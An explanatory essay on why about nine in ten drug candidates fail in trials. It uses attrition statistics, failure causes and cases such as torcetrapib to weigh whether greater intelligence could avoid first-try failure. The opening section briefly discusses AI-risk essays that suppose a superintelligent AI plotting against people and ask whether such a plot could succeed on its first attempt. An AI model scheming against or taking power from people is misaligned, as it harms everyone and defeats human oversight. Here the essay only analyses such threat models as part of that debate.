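# Drug trial failures and whether greater intelligence would prevent failure on the first attempt

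## What is the argument, and how is a drug tested?

A drug candidate is a molecule that researchers have chosen for testing in people after laboratory and animal tests. About nine in ten candidates that start human trials are never approved, according to Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026). The industry calls this attrition. It interests some writers on AI risk because it seems to show very able people repeatedly failing because they lack knowledge.

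Their argument goes roughly as follows. Drug developers are skilled and well funded, and they have good reason to be careful, since a large late trial can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. They study each candidate for years before testing it in people. Dementia Researcher's *When drug discovery fails* reports that most candidates still fail in people, usually because they do too little for patients or have side effects that doctors cannot manage. The developers therefore seem to lack knowledge of the human body, and thinking harder cannot supply the missing facts. A far more intelligent designer with the same facts would often fail too, at least on the first attempt. First-try failure here means that a plan fails the first time it is used on the real system it was designed for.

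The argument's weak point is inferring from the failures of able people that greater ability would not help. Every designer in the historical record was human, so the record cannot show directly what a much better mind would have done with the same evidence.

The question matters in the debate on AI risk because some predictions of catastrophe rely on an AI whose plans work without much practice. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares guess that a superintelligent AI would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA" and could then design living things to order. Understanding AI's review of the book, *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, replies that organisms are too complex for anyone to predict fully, so even a superintelligence would have to run slow, error-prone experiments. Two online essays make similar points about an AI that plots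 against people. *Wizards and prophets of AI* doubts that such a plot would succeed on the first try, because human geniuses generally need several. *Contra EY* expects decades of trial and error in which the AI would still depend on human labor. If these essays are right, people might well see a failed attempt before a successful one.

### From target to approval

Suppose researchers want to make a pill for a kidney disease in which scar tissue slowly replaces working tissue. They start with a target, the molecule in the body, usually a protein, that the drug should act on. They notice that scarred kidneys contain a lot of one enzyme, so they choose it as the target and propose a mechanism, the causal chain from the target to the disease. They think the enzyme prompts cells to lay down scar tissue, so a drug that blocks it will slow the scarring and the kidneys will last longer. Each link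 in that chain is a guess about human biology. If the enzyme is a result of the scarring and not a cause, a drug could block it perfectly and do the patient no good.

Someone at a company has to decide whether the guess is worth funding. Jack Scannell, an analyst of drug research who now runs a small biotechnology firm, told Lubroth about one such case in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*. A friend of his had prepared detailed maps of biological pathways for a portfolio committee, but had to replace them with a few boxes and arrows because the board would never have approved the project otherwise.

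Chemists then look for a molecule that blocks the enzyme. They may screen a large library of compounds, keep the "hits" that bind to the enzyme, and improve these through repeated rounds of designing, making and testing until they have a few "leads". The drug also has to survive the stomach, reach the kidney, stay there long enough to work and leave the body without damaging the liver. How the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and removes a drug is called pharmacokinetics. Scannell recalls that when companies first organised their research around single targets, they tuned compounds for potency first and ended up with molecules that had other flaws, which often could not be fixed.

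Researchers test the leads in cells and animals to find out whether they are poisonous and whether they slow scarring, for example in mice whose kidneys have been deliberately damaged. The value of the mouse result depends on its predictive validity, meaning how closely the result of a laboratory, animal or computer test tracks the result in patients. The FDA (the US Food and Drug Administration, which licenses medicines) is moving away from animals as the default for safety testing, and in March 2026 it issued draft guidance on validating other methods. The work up to this point can take five years or more, according to Dementia Researcher, and most compounds do not get through it.

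Our pill does, and so becomes a drug candidate. In the United States, the company must ask the FDA for permission to give it to people. *Step 3*, the agency's public guide to clinical research, lists what the application must contain: animal and toxicity data, manufacturing details, plans for the trials and any earlier results in humans. Reviewers have 30 days to assess it. They can impose a "clinical hold" if the trial would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk, though they rarely do. An ethics board must also approve the trial. In Australia, the ethics board's approval is enough for most early trials, and the company only has to notify the regulator. Teslo would like the United States to copy this system. The FDA has also started a pilot scheme to give its own permission for trials faster, announced in *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026).

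Permission to start a trial depends mainly on safety, and the company does not have to show that the drug will probably work. A guest column in Clinical Leader (2026) argues that high failure rates follow from this, because companies have an incentive to test as many candidates as they can in the hope that one succeeds. If so, the failure rate partly reflects how many unlikely candidates companies choose to test, which is a reason for some caution in treating it as a measure of how little anyone knows.

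Phase I mainly tests a drug's safety and dose. It involves 20 to 100 people and takes several months. The volunteers are usually healthy, but cancer drugs are tested in people who have that cancer. Doctors set the first doses from the animal data, then work out how much of the drug the body can tolerate, what the side effects are and how the drug behaves in the blood.

In phase II, up to several hundred people with kidney disease take the pill for several months to two years. This is the first proper look at the drug's efficacy, or whether it improves the disease in patients. The FDA notes that trials of this size are not large enough to show whether the drug will be beneficial, and companies use them partly to plan the next trials.

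Phase III, the large confirmatory stage, typically compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years. Trials for some diseases need far more people. An osteoporosis drug trial has to wait until enough patients have broken a bone, so it typically enrols 10,000 to 16,000 people, follows them for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion, according to Teslo.

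After each phase, the company decides whether to continue to the next one. The FDA offers advice, which the company may ignore, and it can stop a trial that looks dangerous. It cannot make a company continue, and companies sometimes drop a candidate because the money has run out or a rival reached the market first.

If phase III goes well, the company files an application and the FDA decides whether to approve the drug. According to the agency's guide, the developer must have adequate data from two large, controlled trials. But Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, reviewed all the novel drugs the agency approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 the most common number of studies supporting an approval was one. Further trials, known as phase IV, follow several thousand patients once the drug is on sale.

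Two measures recur in discussions of this record. The phase success rate is the share of programmes leaving a phase that move on to the next one. The likelihood of approval is the chance that a programme entering phase I wins approval. Analysts usually calculate it by multiplying the phase success rates, with the success rate at review as the last factor. The FDA gives rounded success rates of 70% for phase I, 33% for phase II and 25 to 30% for phase III. At those rates, 6 or 7 in 100 candidates entering phase I would reach regulatory review. Teslo quotes a much higher average for phase III, about 58%, which would raise the result to 13 in 100. The commonly quoted figure of one in ten falls between these two results.

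### In what sense a trial is a first try

In 2021 the neurologist Jeffrey Rothstein became principal investigator of a trial of BIIB078, a drug for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Some patients have a mutation in the gene C9orf72. Cells copy the mutated DNA into RNA, and BIIB078, a short synthetic strand of nucleic acid, suppresses the RNA copied from one of the two DNA strands. Rothstein thought the preparation was complete. The drug was safe in mice, did not poison human brain cells, and did what its designers wanted. In the phase I trial, the patients' strength, breathing and physical function did not improve, and the blood level of a protein associated with nerve damage rose compared with placebo. Rothstein told Dementia Researcher that this was "180 degrees opposite" of all the earlier research. His only hypothesis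 is that the team suppressed the RNA from the wrong strand, though targeting that strand had worked in mice.

This is a first try in the sense that nobody had given the drug to patients before, so the plan had never been tested on the real system. But researchers had already spent years testing in substitutes for that system: cells in dishes, mice, and whatever other models of the disease they had. A candidate gets into a trial only by passing those tests, so, as Scannell remarked to Lubroth, any drug that fails in people presumably worked pretty well in the mice and cell lines beforehand. The failures therefore show where the substitutes differ from patients.

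A drug also has more than one first try. Phase I is the first time people take the drug, phase II is usually the first serious test of efficacy, and phase III is often the first comparison large enough to trust. A drug can pass one phase and fail the next. The oncologist Yelena Janjigian tested domvanalimab, an antibody that blocks a receptor on immune cells, together with another immunotherapy and chemotherapy in 41 people with cancers of the stomach and gullet. Their median survival was 26.7 months, while patients on the usual treatment typically live just over a year. The phase III trial then stopped early because the combination did not improve survival over the usual treatment. The earlier evidence was misleading even though it came from patients with the disease. In a trial of only 41 people, chance or the choice of patients can produce that kind of gap in survival. Janjigian says she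 does not know why the two results differed.

Researchers also learn from failed trials. Teslo distinguishes trials that validate a drug, the main purpose of phase III, from trials that teach researchers how a drug and a disease behave, the main purpose of earlier phases. The BIIB078 trial served the second purpose even though it failed, because its result led Rothstein's team to its current work on the RNA from the other strand.

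### Two readings of the record

Some people think a more intelligent reasoner could have predicted what BIIB078 would do from the evidence available in 2021. They hold that reasoning is what limits such predictions, and that the facts needed to predict many failures already exist, scattered across old trials, papers and databases, but humans have not managed to put them together. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues more generally that better thinking can replace some tests, because past observations may already contain the answer. Better thinkers can also find faster tests, or run many rough ones in parallel and separate their results afterwards. The supplement acknowledges that even extremely intelligent reasoners must sometimes wait for an experiment to finish.

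If this is right, more capable designers should fail less at every stage. They would choose better molecules, so fewer candidates would turn out to be toxic or leave the blood too quickly. They would also choose better targets, so more candidates would help patients in phases II and III. They should improve even on new targets in poorly understood diseases, where human designers have done worst.

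The rival view is that progress is limited by data. Santoro (2026) divides failures into those where the molecule is wrong and those where "the biological bet behind it is wrong". Designing a molecule is a problem of chemistry and physics, with firm rules and many past results to learn from. Whether blocking our imaginary enzyme would save a kidney depends on causal mechanisms that scientists understand only in part. To understand more, they need, among other things, perturbation data, which are measurements of what happens to a biological system after a deliberate change such as switching off a gene. Scannell says in the interview with Lubroth that computation in biology is in many cases "data-limited rather than algorithm-limited", and that building new data is often slow. Teslo thinks the most important data can come only from trials in people, so better predictions would have to wait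 for the trials they were supposed to shorten.

On this view, abler designers should fail less only where good data exist. They should do better in Phase I, where much depends on the properties of the molecule. Efficacy failures should persist, with exceptions such as diseases with a good animal model and targets with genetic support, meaning evidence that natural variants in the gene for the target alter the risk of the disease. Teslo gives the example of osteoporosis. Female rats lose bone after surgeons remove their ovaries, much as women do after menopause, and drugs that work in these rats tend to work in women. Phase III trials in osteoporosis succeed 83.7% of the time, compared with an average of about 58%. Osteoporosis researchers are presumably no more intelligent than researchers in other fields, so the difference fits this view, although one disease is weak evidence and something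 other than the rat model may account for part of the gap.

The two views also imply different results if the data improve but the designers stay the same. The success rate should rise if data are the limit, but if reasoning is the limit, the designers should leave much of the new information unused, as they did with the old.

AI-discovered drugs can be used to test these predictions. The term covers drugs whose target, molecule or intended disease was found largely with machine learning, and it has no agreed threshold. Several have reached large trials, but none had full FDA approval as of November 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. A company that uses AI to design a new molecule against an old, well-understood target may see few efficacy failures, but the credit would belong largely to the people who worked out the target decades ago. According to an article in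 the Timmerman Report, much AI work remains concentrated on finding molecules, where labelled data are plentiful, even though better results around phase II would be more valuable. Ordinary phase II failure rates for AI-discovered drugs could therefore mean that the biology is too difficult even for good reasoning, or that hardly anyone has yet applied such reasoning to the choice of target.

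## How many drug candidates fail, and is unknown biology the reason?

The figure of nine in ten comes from multiplying phase success rates. An industry report on the years 2011 to 2020, which Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025) quote in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, covered 9,704 programmes at 1,779 companies. The success rates were 52.0% for phase I, 28.9% for phase II, 57.8% for phase III and 90.6% for regulatory review. The likelihood of approval was therefore:

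0.520 × 0.289 × 0.578 × 0.906 = 0.079, or 7.9%

Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, repeated the sum for 2014 to 2023. He used 10,954 programmes from the same commercial database, Biomedtracker, and every rate except the last had fallen:

0.473 × 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918 = 0.067, or 6.7%

Suppose 1,000 programmes enter phase I and succeed at these latest rates. About 473 go on to phase II, 132 to phase III and 73 to the regulator, and 67 win approval. Phase II has the lowest success rate, but phase I removes more programmes because all 1,000 enter it. Of the 933 that fail, about 527 stop in phase I, 341 in phase II, 60 in phase III and 6 at regulatory review.

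The multiplication combines results from different generations of drugs, so no real group of drugs has exactly this history. For example, a drug that left phase III in 2014 had probably entered phase I several years earlier, when a larger share of drugs passed.

### Why the estimates disagree

Published estimates of the share of drugs entering clinical trials that are eventually approved range from under 7% to over 25%, according to Schuhmacher and colleagues. The familiar 10% benchmark comes from a 2014 journal article, which Chancellor says put the rate at 10.4%. Wong, Siah and Lo (2019) found a rate of 13.8% in an analysis of more than 21,000 compounds, which the newsletter Deep Phenotype cites in *Sources & Evidence*. Large companies also have higher approval rates than the benchmark.

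| Analysis | Years covered | What it counts | Likelihood of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal article of 2014 | 2003–2011 | Each pairing of a drug with a disease | 10.4% |
| The same article | 2003–2011 | Each drug in its leading disease | 15.3% |
| Industry report | 2011–2020 | Each pairing of a drug with a disease | 7.9% |
| Chancellor | 2014–2023 | Each pairing of a drug with a disease | 6.7% |
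| Schuhmacher and colleagues | 2006–2022 | Each drug at 18 large companies, up to its first approval | 14.3% |

Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Suppose a company tests one antibody in asthma, eczema and three other diseases, and wins approval only for eczema. That is one success and no failures if you count drugs, but one success and four failures if you count drug-disease pairs. The 2014 article calculated the success rate both ways from the same data, and got 10.4% counting every pair and 15.3% counting only each drug's leading disease.

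For an argument about first attempts, it seems better to count results only in each drug's leading disease, since companies often try a drug first where the scientific case is strongest and add other diseases later. But this count understates failures. When a drug fails in its leading disease and is still in trials for another, the database makes the other disease the leading one and drops the earlier failure from the count.

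The success rate also depends on how analysts treat unfinished programmes. Suppose 100 programmes have entered phase II, and 20 have moved on, 50 have stopped and 30 are still running. The usual method ignores the 30 and gives a success rate of 20 out of 70, or 29%. Dividing by all 100 would give 20%, but this treats programmes that may yet succeed as failures. Companies do not always announce that they have stopped a programme. The 2014 article counted a programme as suspended when there was conclusive evidence that the company had stopped it, or when the company had not been in touch with regulators for several years.

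Schuhmacher and colleagues object to multiplying the phases' success rates, because some companies now run phases I and II as one continuous trial or go straight from phase I to phase III. They instead counted the drugs tested and the approvals won. The 18 companies tested 2,092 active ingredients between 2006 and 2022 and won 274 approvals, a pooled rate of 13.1%. The 14.3% figure is the average of the companies' separate rates, which gives Novo Nordisk, with 29 drugs, the same weight as Pfizer, with 234.

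Drugs still in development are a problem for this method too. A drug that entered its first trial in 2021 had almost no chance of approval by the end of 2022, which pulls the rate down, and the rate could not be corrected for trials that overlapped the start or end of the study period. Large companies' purchases of drugs from other firms may push the rate up. Between 2015 and 2021, large companies obtained about 65% of their newly approved drugs from outside, mostly from biotech firms. If they bought many of these after promising early trials, the failures of similar drugs stayed on the smaller firms' records.

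A failure rate of nine in ten is therefore a reasonable round figure when each pairing of a drug with a disease is counted separately, though the rate has been slightly higher in recent years. For individual drugs at large companies, the failure rate is closer to six in seven.

### Differences between diseases, and the fall over time

In Chancellor's data, the likelihood of approval varies about fourfold between disease areas. It is 19.1% for blood diseases, 17.0% for skin diseases and 14.8% for metabolic diseases, but only 6.4% for kidney disease, 6.0% for cardiovascular disease, 5.3% for neurology, 4.7% for cancer and 4.5% for respiratory disease. He attributes the variation to how well researchers understand each disease, whether they have reliable ways to measure improvement, how many competitors there are and what regulators require.

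Lack of understanding cannot explain the whole ranking. Psychiatric drugs succeed more often (8.8%) than cardiovascular drugs, although doctors know far more about how arteries become blocked than about what causes schizophrenia. Differences in the evidence required probably explain part of this. A trial of a new heart drug often has to show that it prevents heart attacks and deaths in patients who already take effective medicines, which requires thousands of patients and several years. A psychiatric trial can measure symptoms over weeks or months.

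Cancer drugs also fail for commercial reasons. Many companies develop close copies of one another's cancer drugs, and Chancellor expects only the most distinctive ones to have reasonable market prospects. He calls lack of market potential a leading reason for stopping a drug. Cancer makes up a large and growing share of all programmes, so its low success rate lowers the industry average.

The overall success rate has fallen with each edition of the Biomedtracker analysis, from 10.4% in 2014 to 9.6% in 2016, 7.9% in 2021 and 6.7% in 2024. The largest drop was in phase I, where the success rate fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in 2021–23. Chancellor attributes this to companies now enrolling patients in phase I more often and looking for early signs of benefit, so they can stop weak drugs before paying for larger trials. But success rates in phases II and III also fell, and they should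 have risen if this were the whole explanation.

The decline in success rates must come from what companies attempt, when they stop and whom they compete with, since biologists knew no less in 2023 than in 2006. In *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, Norstella, which owns Citeline and its Biomedtracker database, attributes the decline to harder diseases and crowded markets. Slides from ITIF (2024), a Washington think tank, also link lower success over the decade to greater scientific risk. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* reports early evidence that AI-enabled programmes at emerging companies have higher success rates.

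Companies could raise the success rate by pursuing less ambitious drugs. Chancellor points out that if every programme were designed to succeed, the industry would produce only "me-too" drugs, which imitate existing ones.

### The causes that companies report

*Failure of Investigational Drugs in Late-Stage Clinical Development* (Hwang, Carpenter and colleagues, 2016) tracked 640 new drugs that entered phase III, or another trial meant to support approval, between 1998 and 2008. It covered only the first disease for which each company developed its drug. By the end of 2015, the FDA had approved 230 of the drugs, another 66 had won approval only in other countries, and 344 (54%) had failed.

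The team looked for the reasons in regulatory filings, press releases, stock analysts' reports and transcripts of companies' calls with investors. They attributed 195 of the failures (57%) to lack of efficacy, 59 (17%) to safety problems and 74 (22%) to commercial or other strategic reasons, such as bankruptcy. They could not find a reason for the remaining 16.

The researchers attributed a failure to "efficacy" when, for example, the drug did not show a statistically significant benefit over whatever the trial compared it with. That describes the trial's result but doesn't explain what caused it. In the safety group, 10 drugs increased the risk of death and 18 had other serious effects such as cancer, stroke or sepsis, but for 21 the company did not disclose the safety problem or needed to do more safety tests.

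The FDA approved 42% of the drugs sponsored by large companies and 28% of those sponsored by companies with annual revenue under $1 billion. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the type of disease, the novelty of the biological pathway and several other factors. A sponsor's revenue doesn't change how a drug acts in the body, so money, experience or the choice of candidates must account for some of the failures. Small companies' failures were also more likely to have commercial reasons.

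If unknown biology causes most failures, drugs with untried mechanisms should fail most often. In Vivo's *Why Products Fail in Phase III* (2006), a trade-press analysis, found that a novel mechanism was the most important predictor of failure. It also found that half of the small-molecule drugs that failed in pivotal trials did no better than a placebo. Hwang and colleagues give the idea less support. They classed 56% of their drugs as acting on a novel pathway, meaning one for which the FDA had not yet approved any drug, but the factors they found most strongly linked to approval were rare-disease status, cancer and company size.

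Phase II has a somewhat different pattern. *Phase II failures* (Arrowsmith, 2011) covers 108 failures from 2008 to 2010, including new drugs and major new uses of existing ones. Companies gave reasons for 87 of them, of which 44 (51%) were for insufficient efficacy, 25 (29%) for strategic reasons and 17 (19%) for safety.

Of the 25 strategic failures, 16 involved targets that earlier work had validated, such as factor Xa, a protein involved in blood clotting. Arrowsmith suspects that companies dropped some of these drugs because they had no clear advantage over rivals that were further ahead. The same may be true of the 21 failures without a stated reason, since 17 of them also involved validated targets. If so, these failures are weak evidence that unknown biology is why drugs fail.

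Deep Phenotype quotes Arrowsmith's finding that 66% of phase III failures from 2007 to 2010 were due to lack of efficacy, 21% to safety and 7% to commercial reasons. The commercial share is a third of what Hwang and colleagues found. Part of the gap may be because small companies sponsored 42% of the drugs in Hwang's study. The two analyses may also have used different criteria to separate disappointing results from business decisions.

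### Three kinds of efficacy failure

Deep Phenotype distinguishes three reasons a drug can fail to help patients: its mechanism is wrong, too little of it acts on the target, or the trial was flawed. For the imaginary kidney drug from the previous section, the mechanism is wrong if the enzyme is only a by-product of scarring. If the enzyme does cause scarring but patients cannot tolerate enough of the pill to block it in the kidney, the mechanism may be right and the molecule or dose is at fault. If the pill works but the company tests it in too few people, or in people whose kidneys have already failed, the trial may miss the benefit.

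Sun and colleagues (2022) argue that too little drug reaching the diseased tissue accounts for a meaningful share of both efficacy and safety failures. According to Deep Phenotype, they support the argument with individual cases and do not estimate the share. An estimate would be very hard to make because researchers do not systematically measure how much drug reaches human tissues. The concentration in a tumour or the brain can be quite different from the concentration in a blood sample.

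Most evidence on flawed trials is about recruitment. Fogel (2018), also summarised by Deep Phenotype, reported that only 31% of 114 publicly funded British trials met their original recruitment target, and that slow enrolment is the most common reason for ending a trial early. Stopping a trial early usually does not end the drug programme, because the company can redesign the trial and run it again. Recruitment problems therefore explain many failed trials but probably far fewer abandoned drugs.

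Failures caused by poor choices of patients or outcome measure are harder to classify. Someone who understood the disease better would know which patients are likely to respond and what to measure in them. A flawed trial can therefore also result from not understanding the mechanism, as Deep Phenotype points out.

Researchers can sometimes tell the three kinds apart by measuring the target, or something close to it, in patients. If the measurement does not change, too little of the drug is acting. If it changes as planned in a large, well-run trial and the patients do no better, the mechanism is the most likely cause of the failure.

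A trial that reported in November 2026 comes close to that ideal. It tested pelacarsen, a drug that lowers lipoprotein(a), a cholesterol-carrying particle in the blood that genetic studies had long linked to heart disease. The trial enrolled 8,323 patients with cardiovascular disease and high levels of the particle (Campbell, 2026, *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*). The drug lowered those levels by an average of 78%, according to the American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026), but it did not significantly reduce cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and the other events the trial counted.

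The drug lowered the level of the particle by 78%, so too small a dose probably does not explain the result, and a trial of that size should detect a substantial benefit. But the result does not prove that the particle is harmless. People who inherit a low level have it all their lives, whereas these patients were already ill when treatment began, so lowering it earlier might have had a different effect.

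The cause of most failures is less clear. FDA's *Case Studies Where Phase 2 and Phase 3 Trials had Divergent Results* (2017) describes 22 drugs, vaccines and devices that looked promising in phase II but disappointed in phase III, 14 on efficacy, one on safety and seven on both. Bitopertin, a drug for schizophrenia, reduced symptoms such as social withdrawal by 25% compared with placebo in an eight-week trial of more than 320 patients. Three larger trials later tracked over 1,800 patients for a year or more, and two found no significant benefit. The early effect might have been due to chance, or real but temporary.

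Phase III trials confirmed that brivanib, a liver cancer drug, acted against tumours. But patients on brivanib lived for a median of 9.5 months, compared with 9.9 for those on the existing drug, sorafenib, so the trial could not establish that brivanib was at least about as good. In patients who had already taken sorafenib, brivanib did not significantly lengthen life compared with a placebo. If the company had run only the comparison with sorafenib, the failure would not have shown whether brivanib was useless or merely no better than sorafenib.

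The FDA chose the 22 products to cover a wide variety of conditions and did not try to explain why they failed, so they cannot be used to estimate how common each cause of failure is. But a plausible mechanism is weak evidence of benefit, since nearly all of these products had one.

The best evidence that wrong mechanisms are the main cause of failure comes from AstraZeneca. After the company tightened its choice of candidates, its scientists concluded that incorrect hypotheses were the major remaining cause. This was their judgement of their own programmes, and they did not publish a count that would let others divide the remaining failures among the three kinds.

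### The case of torcetrapib

Pfizer reportedly spent over $800 million on torcetrapib, a heart drug. The drug acted on its target as intended but harmed patients, and researchers have argued ever since about why.

People with more HDL ("good") cholesterol tend to have less heart disease, and people with more LDL ("bad") cholesterol tend to have more. A protein called CETP moves cholesterol in the blood from HDL particles to LDL particles. The plan was to block CETP, which should raise HDL cholesterol, lower LDL cholesterol and so prevent heart attacks.

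Blocking CETP had more evidence behind it than many drug mechanisms. In 1990 researchers found that people with an inherited lack of CETP had very high HDL, and high HDL was associated with less coronary disease, according to *Obicetrapib—the Rebirth of CETP Inhibitors?*. Removing the CETP gene from laboratory animals slowed the build-up of fatty deposits in their arteries, and adding it sped up the build-up. Blocking CETP also protected rabbits, according to *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors*.

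Early human trials went well too. In healthy volunteers, the highest dose of torcetrapib tested blocked over 80% of CETP's activity and raised HDL by up to 90%, according to *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events*. In phase II, some patients' blood pressure rose slightly.

The phase III trial, ILLUMINATE, enrolled 15,067 people at high risk of heart attack or stroke. All took atorvastatin, a standard drug that lowers LDL, and half took torcetrapib as well. The investigators planned to follow them for an average of four and a half years. After a year, HDL cholesterol in the torcetrapib group had risen 72%, from 49 to 83 milligrams per decilitre, and LDL had fallen about 21.5 milligrams per decilitre.

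Pfizer stopped the trial on 2 December 2006, after a median follow-up of 550 days. MDedge reported that an interim count had found 82 deaths in the torcetrapib group and 51 in the comparison group. The American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010) gives the final results. Major cardiovascular events affected 6.2% of the torcetrapib group and 5.0% of the comparison group, a 25% increase in risk. Death from any cause affected 1.2% and 0.8% respectively, a 58% increase. Cardiovascular causes killed 49 patients in the torcetrapib group and 35 in the comparison group, and other causes killed 40 and 20.

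The investigators could not settle on a cause for the deaths in the torcetrapib group. Systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two readings) had risen by an average of 5.4 points, which made it the obvious explanation, but patients with a smaller increase died more often than those with a larger one, 1.5% against 0.9%. The group also had higher levels of aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. So even someone who had taken the warning in the early trials seriously could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

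A later paper, *Obicetrapib: Reversing the Tide of CETP Inhibitor Disappointments*, attributes torcetrapib's effects unrelated to CETP, including the rises in blood pressure and aldosterone, to the drug's structure. It says none of the later CETP inhibitors had the features responsible. Evidence from rats supports this explanation, since torcetrapib raised their blood pressure even though they do not make CETP.

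*High-Density Lipoprotein*, a sceptical review of the HDL theory, accepts that the blood-pressure effect had nothing to do with CETP but doubts that such side effects explain the failure. If raising HDL and lowering LDL had brought the expected benefits, it argues, deaths should have fallen steeply. The side effects would then have had to cancel that benefit and also cause the extra harm, which the review calculates as a 125% increase in mortality. The calculation is rough, and it mistakes a 25% rise in cardiovascular events for a 25% rise in mortality. Still, the argument counts against the view that the HDL theory was right and only the molecule was bad. Dalcetrapib, the next drug against CETP, did not raise blood pressure and did not prevent cardiovascular deaths either.

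A later drug against the same target, anacetrapib, significantly reduced major coronary events over a median of 4.1 years in a trial of 30,449 patients. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition Reduces Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* attributes the benefit of blocking CETP to lower levels of apolipoprotein B, a protein on the surface of LDL and related particles. If this is correct, CETP was a valid target, the designers were wrong to expect the main benefit to come from HDL, and torcetrapib had a separate toxicity that nobody had understood.

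Unknown biology caused torcetrapib to fail in at least two ways, but a count that assigns one cause to each drug can record only one of them. Hwang and colleagues classed an excess of deaths in the treated group as a safety failure. Under that rule, torcetrapib counts as a safety failure, although the theory behind the drug was also at least partly wrong.

### How much failure comes from unknown biology

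Lack of efficacy accounts for between 51% and 66% of failures in phases II and III, depending on the study. Unexpected harm also comes from something developers did not know about the body, so a broad definition of unknown biology should include safety failures. Under that definition, unknown biology accounts for about 70% of failures in Arrowsmith's phase II data and 74% in the late trials that Hwang and colleagues studied. Both figures include drugs that reached their targets in too small an amount or were tested in badly designed trials, and nobody has measured how many of those there are.

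Phase I is a larger gap in the evidence, because none of these studies covers it and it accounts for more than half of all failures at Citeline's latest rates. Applying Arrowsmith's proportions to the phase II failures among the 1,000 programmes from the start of this section, and those of Hwang and colleagues to the later failures, gives about 211 known efficacy failures out of 933, or 23%. If half of the phase I failures were also due to lack of efficacy, the share would be 51%. The exact numbers are unreliable because the data come from different periods, but whether most of the nine in ten fail for lack of efficacy depends on why candidates fail in phase I.

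If unknown biology includes toxicity, it is therefore fair to say that drugs fail in phase III largely because of it, and the same is probably true of phase II. This is plausible for the whole path from phase I to approval, but nobody has shown it.

Failures from the other causes, dose or tissue problems and bad trial design, are not good evidence that the necessary knowledge did not exist. A dose or tissue problem does not disprove the drug's mechanism, and chemists can sometimes solve it with a better molecule, as they did when they made failures from poor pharmacokinetics much rarer. A more careful planner with the same facts might have avoided a badly designed trial.

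Commercial failures are weaker evidence still, since a drug that a company drops because a rival reached the market first has not failed in the body. They make up 22% of the late failures in Hwang and colleagues' study and 29% of the explained phase II failures in Arrowsmith's. Some may hide disappointing results, because a company can stop a drug that looked weak and call it a change of strategy. Outsiders can rarely check this. Only six of the 74 drugs that Hwang and colleagues put in the commercial group had their trial results published in a peer-reviewed journal.

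## What has lowered failure rates in the past?

Drug companies have reduced some kinds of failure. If they did so by thinking harder about evidence they already had, a much better reasoner might go further, but it would probably also have needed any new measurements they had to make first. The best-documented cases are the fall in pharmacokinetic failures during the 1990s, AstraZeneca's overhaul of its research after 2010, and the higher success rate of drugs with genetic support.

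### Pharmacokinetics in the 1990s

Poor pharmacokinetics, such as the body absorbing too little of a drug or breaking it down too quickly, caused about 40% of failures in 1991 but only about 10% by 2000. Deep Phenotype credits the drop to fast laboratory tests that companies introduced early in the search for a molecule. It takes both figures from a 2004 review by two industry scientists.

The tests are fairly simple. A chemist can mix a compound with enzymes from human liver and measure how quickly they break it down, or put it on one side of a layer of gut cells and measure how much crosses to the other. If the enzymes broke down our kidney pill too quickly, the chemist would alter the part of the molecule they attack and test the new version. Without these tests, a company might discover the problem only in animals, whose livers differ from ours, or in the first human volunteers.

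New measurements were the main reason for this drop in failures. Pharmacologists already knew that the liver breaks down drugs, but they had no quick way to find out how fast it would break down a particular molecule. Judgement also helped, because companies had to decide to run the tests before spending years on a molecule's potency. A brilliant chemist might have predicted some of the results from a molecule's structure, though chemists learned many of the rules for doing so from tests like these.

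Overall failure fell by much less than the drop from 40% to 10% suggests, since those figures are shares of all failures. Suppose 90 out of 100 candidates fail, 36 of them (40%) because of pharmacokinetics. The other 64 face the remaining risks, and 10 succeed. If better tests cut the pharmacokinetic failures from 36 to 9, another 27 candidates go on to face those risks. If they succeed at the same rate as the other 64, about 4 of them succeed, and the number of successes rises from 10 to 14.

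Something like this seems to have happened. Efficacy failures did not improve over the same period, according to Deep Phenotype. Safety had become a more common reason for companies to stop developing compounds by 2000, according to a 2009 slide from Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, *開発候補化合物の開発中止理由*. However, its share was bound to grow somewhat as the pharmacokinetic share shrank. In the 2003–2011 data, the likelihood of approval was still only 10.4%.

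### AstraZeneca's checklist

AstraZeneca's research was less productive than the industry average in the late 2000s, so its scientists reviewed the company's small-molecule projects from 2005 to 2010. *At AstraZeneca, Occasion for Introspection* (Krol, 2014) reports that an unusually large number of the company's drugs passed phase I, but a disproportionate number then failed in phase II. The company had judged teams by how many compounds they had in testing, which gave them a reason to push forward any candidate that met the minimum standard. Teams also kept back-up molecules in case the main one failed, but these were often near copies of it. One project had seven related back-ups, and all failed because of the same toxic effect in preclinical tests.

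The teams had often doubted their own projects. In 40% of the projects that closed for lack of efficacy, they said they lacked clear data linking the target to the disease or a well-validated animal model. Even in phase IIb, the later part of phase II, over 40% of teams reported low confidence in their targets. Projects with better evidence did well. When teams knew of a genetic link between the target and the disease, only 27% of phase II trials had failed by the time of the review. When they started phase IIb with a biomarker for efficacy (a measurable sign in the body that the drug is working), only 18% had failed. Hindsight may have affected some of these answers, since people who know a project failed may remember more doubts than they had at the time.

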